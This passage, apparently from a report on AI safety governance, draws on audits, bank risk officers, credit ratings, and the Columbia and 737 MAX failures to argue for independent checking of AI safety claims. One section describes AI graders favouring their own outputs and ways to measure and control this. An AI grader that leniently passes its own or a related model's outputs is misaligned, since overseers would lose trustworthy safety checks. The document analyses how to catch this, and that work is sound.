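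Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The researchers decided which side each expert would think had hired them, whereas lawyers in ordinary trials can pick experts who already agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the effect as dramatic and much larger on the more subjective instrument. This suggests that AI companies should worry most about the safety claims that depend most on judgement. A checker who counts how many of 100 fresh prompts produced a working recipe has less room to favour one side than a checker who rates a model's overall risk as "low" or "moderate".

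### Why disclosure may not help

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call disclosure the one striking constant among otherwise diverse policies. An AI company could adopt it today by adding the line "The team that made this fix also ran this test" to each test report.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse. People who know that an adviser has a conflict generally still don't discount the advice enough. An adviser who has disclosed the conflict may also exaggerate more, because she feels she has given fair warning and because she expects her listener to discount her advice. The same researchers examined both motives again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

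Suppose a model's true failure rate is 8 per cent. Builders who don't disclose their conflict of interest report 6 per cent, and the approver believes them, so her estimate is 2 points too low. Builders who do disclose it report 3 per cent. The approver adds 2 points to allow for the conflict and settles on 5 per cent, which is 3 points too low.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the damage. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that the favourable results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An approver in an AI company rarely gets such a clear signal and is more likely to face a colleague who sincerely believes in the fix.

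Competition between advisers might do better than disclosure. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which advisers who had reputations to protect advised clients on the value of jars of coins. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the Gujarat auditors also competed for clients, and competition made them more lenient. Clients in the experiment wanted an accurate value, whereas the owners of polluting plants wanted to pass their audits. An AI company's assessors will therefore gain from a reputation for accuracy only if whoever chooses them wants accurate findings, even unfavourable ones.

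Disclosure is still useful if it leads to another check. An approver who learns that the builders tested their own fix can order a second test on new prompts instead of guessing how much to add to the figure the builders reported.

### Pay for volume and pay for quality

Even a checker with no loyalty to the builders has to make an effort to find problems. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested whether pay affects that effort. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge real past applications for small-business loans. Each session included six applications: four for loans that the borrowers had repaid, one for a loan that had defaulted and one that the original lender had rejected. The officers did not know these proportions.

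The researchers varied what the officers earned for each decision. The last two columns of the table show the earnings from six files, with the rejected application counted as a bad loan.

| Pay scheme (rupees) | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Decline | Best total without reading the files | Total if every decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
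| Weak reward for quality | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong reward for quality | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Perfect checking was worth an extra 200 rupees to the officer under the strong scheme and 20 under the weak one, but it cost the officer 40 rupees under volume pay.

Officers opened about 0.4 more sections of each file under the strong scheme than under the weak one, where they averaged around five of ten. The difference grew to about one section when the researchers charged 3 rupees for each extra section. Officers on the strong scheme were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that had gone bad, and the profit on each approved loan rose by about 3 per cent of the median loan.

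Volume pay raised the approval rate from 71 per cent to about 79 per cent. The officers still turned some applicants down, although every refusal cost them money, and they read about as much as they did under the weak scheme. Cole and colleagues thought the officers kept working because they cared about their careers and reputations.

Officers on volume pay also gave applicants more favourable risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations according to the paper's introduction and 0.16 according to its detailed results. They did so even though the researchers had reminded them that the ratings did not affect their pay and that the staff running the sessions would never review them. The officers may have looked less carefully, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. A bank that looked only at the ratings could mistake a worse set of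 loans for a safer one. An AI company that rewards its checkers for clearing launches could misread their risk scores in the same way.

Rewards for quality had less effect when they were delayed. In one estimate from the sessions with charges, officers on the strong scheme opened 1.2 more sections than those on the weak scheme when paid at once, but about 0.5 fewer when paid three months later. This weakens the case for tying a checker's pay to failures after release, since harm from an AI model may take far longer than three months to appear. A second test within days would give a checker feedback while she still cared about the result.

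Choosing the right people may matter as much as paying them well. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45 per cent more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from the weak scheme to the strong one raised effort by 23 per cent. However, the officers had only one task, so the experiment could not show whether the reward would lead them to neglect other work.

### AI models as checkers

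AI companies often use a language model to grade another model's answers, because people can't read them all. The grader has no fee or career at stake, so the pay reforms from Gujarat can't change how it grades. But it may favour its own answers, or those of a closely related model, a bias called *self-preference*. A company can't learn the size of this bias from experiments on people, so it has to measure the bias for each grader and each kind of test.

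A model may score its own answers higher because they are better, so a higher score doesn't prove bias. Suppose a company has people identify 100 dangerous answers from model A and 100 from an unrelated model B. When model A grades them, it misses 20 of its own and 12 of B's. Its own dangerous answers may be harder to spot, so the company gives the same 200 to a third, unrelated grader, which misses 15 of A's and 12 of B's. Difficulty then seems to explain 3 points of the 8-point gap, leaving 5 that may be self-preference. With only 100 answers from each model, a 5-point difference could easily be luck, so a serious test would need many more.

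Several controls could reduce the bias. Removing the name of the model that wrote an answer is easy, but a grader may still respond to a familiar style. Rewriting the answers in neutral wording hides the style but may also remove the dangerous detail. A grader from another developer is less closely related to the model being graded, but models trained on similar text can miss the same problems, so agreement between two graders is weaker evidence than it seems. Narrow questions, such as whether an answer names a working ingredient, leave less room for the grader's preferences than a general safety score.

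Having people re-read a random sample of graded answers can catch a grader's errors whatever their cause, as the repeat readings did in Gujarat. Suppose a grader examines 10,000 answers, correctly flags 100 as dangerous and passes 9,900. People re-read a random 500 of the passes and find 5 dangerous answers. That 1 per cent rate suggests that the grader missed about 99 dangerous answers, so the true total is nearly twice the 100 reported. The sample has to include answers that passed, because re-reading only the flagged ones would never reveal a miss.

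Builders can also recreate the old Gujarat audit market if they choose the grader. A team that tries five graders, or five versions of the grading instructions, and keeps the one that reports the fewest failures is choosing a lenient grader, perhaps without realising it. Someone else should choose the grader and set its instructions before the builders see any scores.

### From auditors to safety teams

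Few of the checkers in these experiments were tied to the people they checked in the way a company's safety staff are. The Gujarat auditors worked for outside firms, the loan officers judged strangers and Moore's auditors had imaginary clients. Even on a flat salary, a safety researcher may own shares that rise with a successful launch, eat lunch with the builders every day and believe that the company's success is good for the world.

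These ties could make the bias worse. If one line about an imaginary employer can shift approvals by 8 points, years of working for a real one might shift them further. But people who joined a company to prevent harm may look for faults even when doing so is against their own interests, much as the loan officers kept turning down applicants when every refusal lost them money. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger, so a company shouldn't assume that its staff's good intentions will outweigh the bias.

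Repeat testing is the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to bring inside a company, because no one has to change employers. A second tester could repeat a random fifth of all safety tests within days, using fresh prompts, without the first tester knowing which ones. This works for dangers that both testers know how to measure, but if neither has thought of a danger, their results will agree and both will miss it.

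Accurate results also have to affect what happens to the model. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those with the most to fear from the regulator. If an AI company launches on schedule whatever the second test finds, its builders have little to fear from a bad result, like a plant slightly over the limit. Better checking will then make the company's records more accurate without changing its models.

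## Statistics from companies: reporting lines, pay and outcomes

The researchers in Gujarat decided which plants got an independent auditor, but in most companies executives decide how independent their own checkers will be. Any difference in results could therefore come from something else those executives did differently. The closest evidence for AI companies comes from banks. Large banks employ a *chief risk officer*, who tracks how much the whole bank could lose and tries to restrain traders and lenders who earn bonuses for taking risks. American banks with listed shares must publish the pay of their five highest-paid executives, so outsiders can see roughly where the risk officer ranks.

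Rank matters because a warning alone may achieve nothing. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) mentions David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac. He tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans (mortgages for people with poor credit) but could not restrain the managers.

### The careful-bank problem

Suppose there are 100 banks. Fifty are cautious, with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a crisis, and 50 are bold, with a 15 per cent chance. Independent risk officers do not change these chances, but 40 of the cautious banks have one and only 10 of the bold banks do. On average, 3.5 of the 50 banks with an independent officer will fail, or 7 per cent. Of the 50 without one, 6.5 will fail, or 13 per cent. The banks with an officer fail about half as often, but only because more of them are cautious.

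If researchers knew how cautious each bank's managers were, they could compare equally cautious banks and would find no difference. But a bank's accounts don't record this, so researchers have to infer it from things like past losses.

The statistics can also understate a risk officer's effect. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a powerful risk officer to manage them. That officer could prevent a great deal of harm, and the bank could still lose more than average.

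### Rank, pay and losses at 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli read the annual filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company every year from 1994 to 2009 on six items. Four items covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

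They combined the six items using *principal component analysis*, which gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. JPMorgan Chase averaged 1.178 on the resulting index in 2005 and 2006, while Citigroup averaged 0.482, about two and a half standard deviations lower.

Their main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. It averaged 4.7 per cent across the whole period. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11 per cent less tail risk. They also had fewer bad loans. Their return on assets was roughly half a percentage point higher, a gain of 89 per cent relative to the average, which was this large mainly because banks were earning so little. Ellul and Yerramilli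 urged great caution about the size of these crisis effects, because the comparison could not account for hidden differences between banks.

The link between a bank's score on the index and its holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis was too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for the disproportionate share held by the very largest banks. Before that adjustment, banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of these securities.

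The longer record, from 1995 to 2010, allows more tests of the careful-bank explanation. Across all banks and years, the raw correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was close to zero. Large banks tended to have both higher scores and more tail risk, so higher scores went with lower tail risk only after the researchers adjusted for size and other characteristics. After that adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 5.4 per cent less tail risk, equivalent to an average fall on the worst days of about 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7 per cent.

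They also compared each bank with itself in other years. This removes the effect of any lasting trait, such as a cautious culture, and the estimated reduction grew to 13.2 per cent. It doesn't remove the effects of traits that change. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same month, and the effect of the sale would be wrongly attributed to the promotion.

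To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for a cause of higher scores unrelated to a bank's own appetite for risk. They used the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size, assuming that a bank's later score partly follows its peers' scores. Banks with higher predicted scores still had less tail risk, but the evidence was weaker. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result this strong between 5 and 10 times in 100. The method also assumes that the rise at similar banks was linked to a bank's later risk only through its own risk office. This assumption could fail if regulators who pressed banks of a certain size to strengthen their risk offices also pressed them to lend more carefully.

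Some of the study's own evidence favours the careful-bank explanation. Banks whose shares fell most during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores over the next decade, and they did not strengthen their risk offices any faster than other banks. If banks chose strong officers in response to danger, the banks hit hardest in 1998 should have strengthened their risk offices first. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that both explanations probably matter, and claimed only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not account for the whole result.

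It is also unclear which part of the index accounts for the results. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of board oversight, higher profits in the crisis were linked mainly to the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to board oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone had a clear link to tail risk. Having a chief risk officer cannot explain why some banks did better than others in 2008, because by then every bank in the sample had one, up from 40 per cent in 1994.

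The main index also leaves out the reporting line. A second version added whether the managers' main risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive, and gave similar results. But because that version combines seven items, its results don't show what the reporting line contributed.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' chief risk officers reported to. They collected data on how 372 North American banks were organised in 2006, then tracked the banks' shares from July 2007 to December 2008. Only the larger banks disclosed enough to show whom the chief risk officer reported to, so this comparison covers 85 banks. The table compares the performance of the two groups of interest with that of the rest, after adjustment for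 size, capital, loans and other characteristics.

| Chief risk officer | Banks | Share return over 18 months | Return on equity over 2007 and 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 9.5 percentage points higher |
| Reports to the chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 17 percentage points lower |
| Neither | 72 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

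These differences are huge, given that the average bank among the 85 lost 26 per cent of its share value. The estimates are also very imprecise. The published statistics imply a plausible range of about 7 to 41 percentage points for the benefit of reporting to the board, and of almost nothing to 55 points for the harm of reporting to the chief executive. In a group of only seven banks, one bank that did 70 points worse would lower the average by 10 points.

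The six officers who reported to the chief executive were all senior enough to sit on their bank's executive board, as were five of the seven who reported to the board of directors. Across the sample, a seat on the executive board had no clear relationship with share returns, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on rank in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. But the two studies measure different things, and a seat on the executive board might reduce bad loans without helping the share price.

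Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. In Aebi and colleagues' basic estimate, it had to meet more than six times a year before the benefit of the meetings outweighed the worse results associated with having a committee. Those worse results probably arose because some banks set up a committee when they were already taking large risks or wanted to look careful, not because the committee itself did harm.

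The banks' general caution could again explain the main result. A board that wants to hear bad news may both ask the risk officer to report to it and refuse dangerous business. Aebi and colleagues measured each bank's organisation before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting line. They also adjusted for how each bank's shares had performed in the 1998 crisis, and the difference between banks with the two reporting lines remained. But they acknowledged that they had no valid instrument, meaning a source of variation in reporting lines unrelated to a bank's other qualities. They could therefore do less than Ellul and Yerramilli to rule out general caution as the explanation.

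What the board wants also matters. Among all 372 banks, those with more independent directors did slightly worse in the crisis, if anything, and so did those with more directors from finance. Aebi and colleagues suggested that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A risk officer who reports to such a board avoids the chief executive's pressure but faces the same pressure from the board. An AI company's head of safety could be in the same position if the board's members care mostly about growth.

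### Pay, promotion and the checker's standing

Pay is a convenient measure of a risk officer's rank. Ellul and Yerramilli compared their results with those of a study of mortgage lenders, *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009). They report that it found lower default rates on mortgages issued by lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. For example, if the five earned $10 million in total and the risk manager earned $1.5 million, that share would be 15 per cent.

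This doesn't show that raising a risk manager's salary prevents defaults. A lender that cares about loan quality may pay more to attract a good risk manager, and a risk manager may earn more because past loans turned out well. The measure is also in some doubt, since Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe it as measuring the power of the chief financial officer, who may have other reasons to want more lending.

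The form of pay could matter as much as the amount. Ellul and Yerramilli left out shares and options when they measured a risk officer's pay, because an officer who holds many of them may have little reason to restrain risk-taking. A head of safety paid mostly in company stock would therefore score lower on their measure than her total pay suggests.

Using differences in how easily lenders could sell their loans to investors, Keys and colleagues found, as their main result, that more heavily regulated lenders issued *worse* loans. They offered this as possible evidence about weaknesses in the market for resold loans. The finding concerns outside supervision, so it doesn't contradict the result on risk managers' pay, but it is a reason not to assume that every additional layer of checking improves the product.

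Future pay can also compromise a checker. Some companies place promising employees in internal audit for a few years to train them for management. An auditor in that position may soon work for the manager she is auditing. Messier and colleagues (2011) found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that did this. In an accompanying experiment, external auditors considered internal auditors on this path less objective but no less competent.

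Higher fees suggest that external auditors did more work or charged for extra risk. They don't show that the internal auditors missed anything. Companies with such training programmes may also have more complicated accounts, which cost more to audit. An AI company that rotates engineers through its safety team could reduce the conflict of interest by barring them from returning to a team whose claims they had recently checked.

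### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison, because the same checker changed who paid it. A rating agency judges how likely a bond's issuer is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers instead. Jiang and colleagues point out that its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so from 1970 to 1974 issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

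Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most to gain from a generous rating.

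Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's rules out some explanations, such as a recession that made every bond riskier in 1974, because that should have affected both agencies' ratings. Differences between careful and careless firms are also less of a problem than in the bank studies, since S&P was broadly the same organisation before and after the switch. But this was one switch at one company, and S&P could have changed its staff or methods around the same time.

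A more serious objection is that the higher ratings may have been more accurate. Issuers who pay for a rating may share more information with the agency, and that information could matter most for weaker bonds. This would explain part of the pattern without any bias. It doesn't explain as easily why the increase also depended on expected fees, unless the issuers who paid most also had the most information to share.

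Defenders of the issuer-pays model argue that no single fee is worth risking investors' trust, because a rating agency's whole business depends on it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings from 1997 to 2007, describes this argument but notes that several studies have found that the source of payment affects ratings on average.

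The market may correct some of the error in issuer-paid ratings. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, connects more favourable issuer-paid ratings with some firms' decisions to borrow from lenders such as banks instead of selling bonds to the public. One reading is that bond buyers saw a less favourable rating and discounted the more favourable one. They could do so only because somebody had paid for a second opinion, which people who use an AI model rarely have.

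### What an AI study would have to measure

An equivalent study of AI companies would start by recording, for each sign-off, who tested the safety claim, who approved it, who set their pay, and what each of them stood to gain from a launch. An organisation chart wouldn't be enough, because companies reorganise and the person who approves a model in practice may not be the one named on it.

A study of AI companies would also need an outcome as objective as a bank's losses. Public incidents are a poor substitute, since a company with a strong safety team may find and disclose more of them. A better measure would be the share of approved claims that fail when outside testers repeat the test with held-out prompts. The study would have to include models that the company delayed or never released, or it would miss the cases in which a checker blocked or delayed a release. Because careful companies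 may be more likely to separate sign-off from development, it would also need evidence of how cautious each company was before it changed its reporting lines. Ideally, the change would come from outside, such as from a new law that applied to only some companies.

Even with perfect records, there are too few AI companies to measure how separate sign-off affects the rate of serious incidents. Suppose it cuts a company's yearly chance of one from 10 to 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study would need about 430 company-years with separate sign-off and 430 without. Six companies would take more than 140 years to provide that much data.

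Studying safety claims would be faster, because one company makes many of them. But claims from the same company share staff, tools and habits, so each new one adds less information than a claim from somewhere else. Suppose each of six companies supplies 40 claims, and the correlation between results within a company is 0.1. The 240 claims are then worth only about as much as

240 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 49

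independent ones. If three of the companies have separate sign-off and three don't, the comparison is weaker still. Even if separation had no effect at all, the three companies that use it would take the top three places by luck 1 time in 20. And if they did come top for a reason, the reason might be that careful companies had chosen separation.

A single company could avoid that last problem by assigning checkers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Some claims would go to a checker in the builders' reporting line and others to a checker outside it, and a third person would retest them all. About 120 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in false passes from 30 to 15 per cent, if the claims were reasonably independent. The result would apply to that company's staff and culture, and the company would have to be willing to publish it.

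## Accident investigations and engineering rules on independence

Accident investigators study one failure at a time, so they can't compare dozens of organisations as the bank researchers did. But they can read internal emails, interview the people involved and work out who knew about a danger and whom they told. Two aerospace failures are especially useful: the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In both, the people who checked safety claims depended on the organisation that made those claims.

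### Columbia and the launch schedule

Foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck its left wing during launch on 16 January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth sixteen days later, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam. But debris had hit the shuttle on every flight without ever destroying one, so managers came to see the damage as something to repair between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) argues that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

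NASA's leaders had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. The shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA every month on how many spare days remained, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. To recover lost time, the station programme cut back some tests and ran more tasks in parallel. Managers and workers disagreed about whether there was schedule pressure, and the accident board believed the workers. Its chair, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was pressure while every worker reported a lot of it, according to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*.

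The board accepted that ambitious schedules can be healthy, but it was concerned about how NASA handled evidence that conflicted with them. In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the tank of another shuttle, Atlantis, and gouged one of its booster rockets. NASA told the tank's engineers to find the cause, but let the next two shuttles fly before the answer was due. While the second, Columbia, was in orbit, the manager who chaired the mission's management team looked up the argument for flying after the Atlantis incident and called it "lousy" in an email.

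NASA's headquarters safety office, which was separate from the shuttle programme, had helped to make that argument. It estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off the same place on the next flight, although nobody had changed the tank. Its calculation left out several known foam losses and assumed that no foam had fallen on flights without photographs. The board later found that foam had come off there on about one mission in ten, so the office, despite its independence, had understated the risk roughly tenfold.

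### Safety staff who depended on the programme

Most of the people who checked shuttle safety worked at NASA's field centres, and the shuttle programme bought their services. A programme with less money could buy less checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that safety experts depended for their livelihoods on the programmes they oversaw. The US General Accounting Office had made a similar complaint in 1990 and proposed central funding, which NASA never introduced.

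Reporting lines also overlapped. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He reviewed safety before each launch for headquarters and also advised the programme on safety, so he had to independently assess his own work. The board called his position a single point of failure, an engineering term for a part with no backup.

The safety staff lacked information as well as money. They could not do detailed analyses themselves, so they had to accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always knew more. Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that an approver in this position will mostly approve what the builders propose.

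During Columbia's last flight, the engineers assessing the foam strike asked for photographs of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The accident investigation board said NASA had reversed the burden of proof, because an organisation doing something so dangerous should have to show that the activity is safe. The engineers had to rely on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed to handle. Safety staff attended the meetings where these decisions were made but said little, and none of them questioned the use of the model.

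NASA had received much the same warning after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the chief engineer at headquarters, who was formally responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch. In response, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. But that office had no direct authority over the safety staff at the centres, who were still funded by the programmes.

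### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia board recommended moving control of technical requirements from the programme to an independent technical authority. The authority would set the standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant a *waiver*, which is permission to fly with a part that does not meet a requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told Warwick of FlightGlobal that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

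The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and more than 36 per cent of them had not been reviewed in ten years. An AI company could accumulate exceptions in the same way if each launch manager could excuse one failed test.

The board took its models from the US Navy's submarine programmes and from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks launches for the US Air Force. It reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for rockets in the Air Force's programme, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, and credited the independent checks with reducing engineering errors. This comparison is weak evidence because it came from a briefing at the Aerospace Corporation's own forum, and because the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

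The board wanted approvers who were not only separate from the programme but also knew the machine as well as the programme's staff did and had the money to run their own analysis. It complained that NASA had separated safety engineering from mainstream engineering, leaving it with too little influence on design. It admired the Navy's reactor programme because the engineers who owned the technical requirements were responsible for safety, rather than a separate safety office.

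It left the details to NASA, as Spaceflight Now reported. NASA first gave selected engineers warrants to rule on technical requirements for particular systems. In 2006 it adopted its current structure, which has separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health. Engineers in these chains work beside the project team every day, but the programme does not fund their role, and they report up to senior officials outside it.

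The programme manager still makes the ordinary decisions. When a risk to human life remains, the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, the people who would face it must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. Anyone who disagrees can take a formal dissent to the administrator. An AI company could copy most of these rules, but it could hardly ask everyone a released model might harm for consent.

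The pressures on NASA continued despite the new authority. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, some of NASA's mandatory requirements became "goals" when they proved difficult. In 2006, three months before a planned launch of the shuttle Discovery, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described the agency as again under dangerous pressure to fly. NASA had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it finished testing whether the tank was safe.

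That June, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching Discovery, because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and had to take personal responsibility for doing so. One reason was that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. The safe landing doesn't show that the two officials were wrong, since even a flight with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster will usually land safely.

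### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA has long delegated some approval work because it can't employ enough specialists to examine every part of every new aircraft. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company and a unit of the company's employees makes findings for the FAA. At Boeing, these employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf, but they reported to Boeing, which selected them, paid them and controlled their careers.

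Delegation has the usual advantages of keeping checkers close to the work. A special committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation reviewed certification after both Boeing 737 MAX crashes and concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and the FAA should keep it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, takes a harsher view and describes problems that began before the MAX was certified. FAA investigations had found that employees in the Boeing unit meant to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the FAA set the condition that the unit's two most senior people "will not advocate" for the company.

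During the MAX programme, some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing noticed problems and raised them with colleagues, but did not adequately inform the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reported that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, and that these neither reached the regulator nor led to adequate design changes. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the situation as "catastrophic", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

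NASA's safety staff knew too little to challenge the programme's analysis. Some of Boeing's representatives knew enough, but they told Boeing what they knew instead of telling the FAA, so giving them more expertise would not have solved the problem.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these representatives about their work. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the investigation, wrote that 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure (a figure also reported by The New Daily, 2020) and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured what people felt, so it can't show how many approved something they should have refused. But an AI company could run the same survey cheaply. Boeing had its results four months before the FAA certified the MAX, and the FAA did not send Boeing formal letters of investigation about possible undue pressure until June 2019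 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

Moving the work back to government employees might not have removed the pressure either. In an FAA survey that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, 56 per cent of the agency's own aircraft certification staff, who were not on Boeing's payroll, said outside influence on the FAA was too strong and affected safety.

### The 2020 law and the present delegation

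In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each member of a company's unit individually and provide advisers from its own staff. Supervisors at makers of large airliners can face civil penalties for interfering with a member's work. The law counts harassment, threats, and duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA as interference. It also limits what the FAA can delegate when a critical design depends on untested assumptions about how pilots will behave.

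The members remain Boeing employees. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against members through salaries and layoff rankings. Members had a new reporting line for technical work, but their pay was still partly set through the old one.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a member of the unit had decided a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that an employee outside the unit had then pressed the member to sign it off so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Although the law had not prevented the alleged pressure, it allowed the FAA to seek a penalty for it.

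The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authority for another three years. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. It returned some of that work in September 2025, with Boeing's unit and the FAA's inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If both sides record the defects they find, the FAA could compare Boeing's inspectors with its own on very similar aircraft, which would be better evidence than another accident would provide.

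### Written rules on independence

Other industries have written rules on how independent checkers must be. The US nuclear regulator's quality rule, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, dates from 1970. Its first criterion requires quality staff to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions work. They must report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

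The rule does not require a particular organisational structure. Quality staff can work for the company that runs the reactor, and someone from the same organisation can check a design as long as they did not produce it. This flexibility suits companies of different sizes but leaves open how much independence is "sufficient".

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is more specific. It requires a more independent assessor as the possible harm grows:

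| Worst likely consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person, or an independent department for harder cases |
| Several deaths | Independent department, or an independent organisation for harder cases |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

An independent person must have had no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent organisation must have separate management and resources, although it can belong to the same company if that separation is real. The standard calls for more independence in harder cases, such as when a design is new or complex, or when the team lacks experience with similar designs. The builder's special knowledge is also most valuable in these cases.

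ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, grades independence on a scale from I0 to I3. At I1, a different person must do the check. At I2, the checker must come from a different team and have a different direct manager. At I3, the checker must be independent of the builder's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The required level depends on how severe a hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it.

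ISO 26262 also requires I3 for reviews of the hazard analysis that produces these ratings. Otherwise a builder could rate a danger as mild to qualify for a less independent check. An AI company has the same weakness if the team that trained a model also decides its risk category.

### Applying the scale to the invented release

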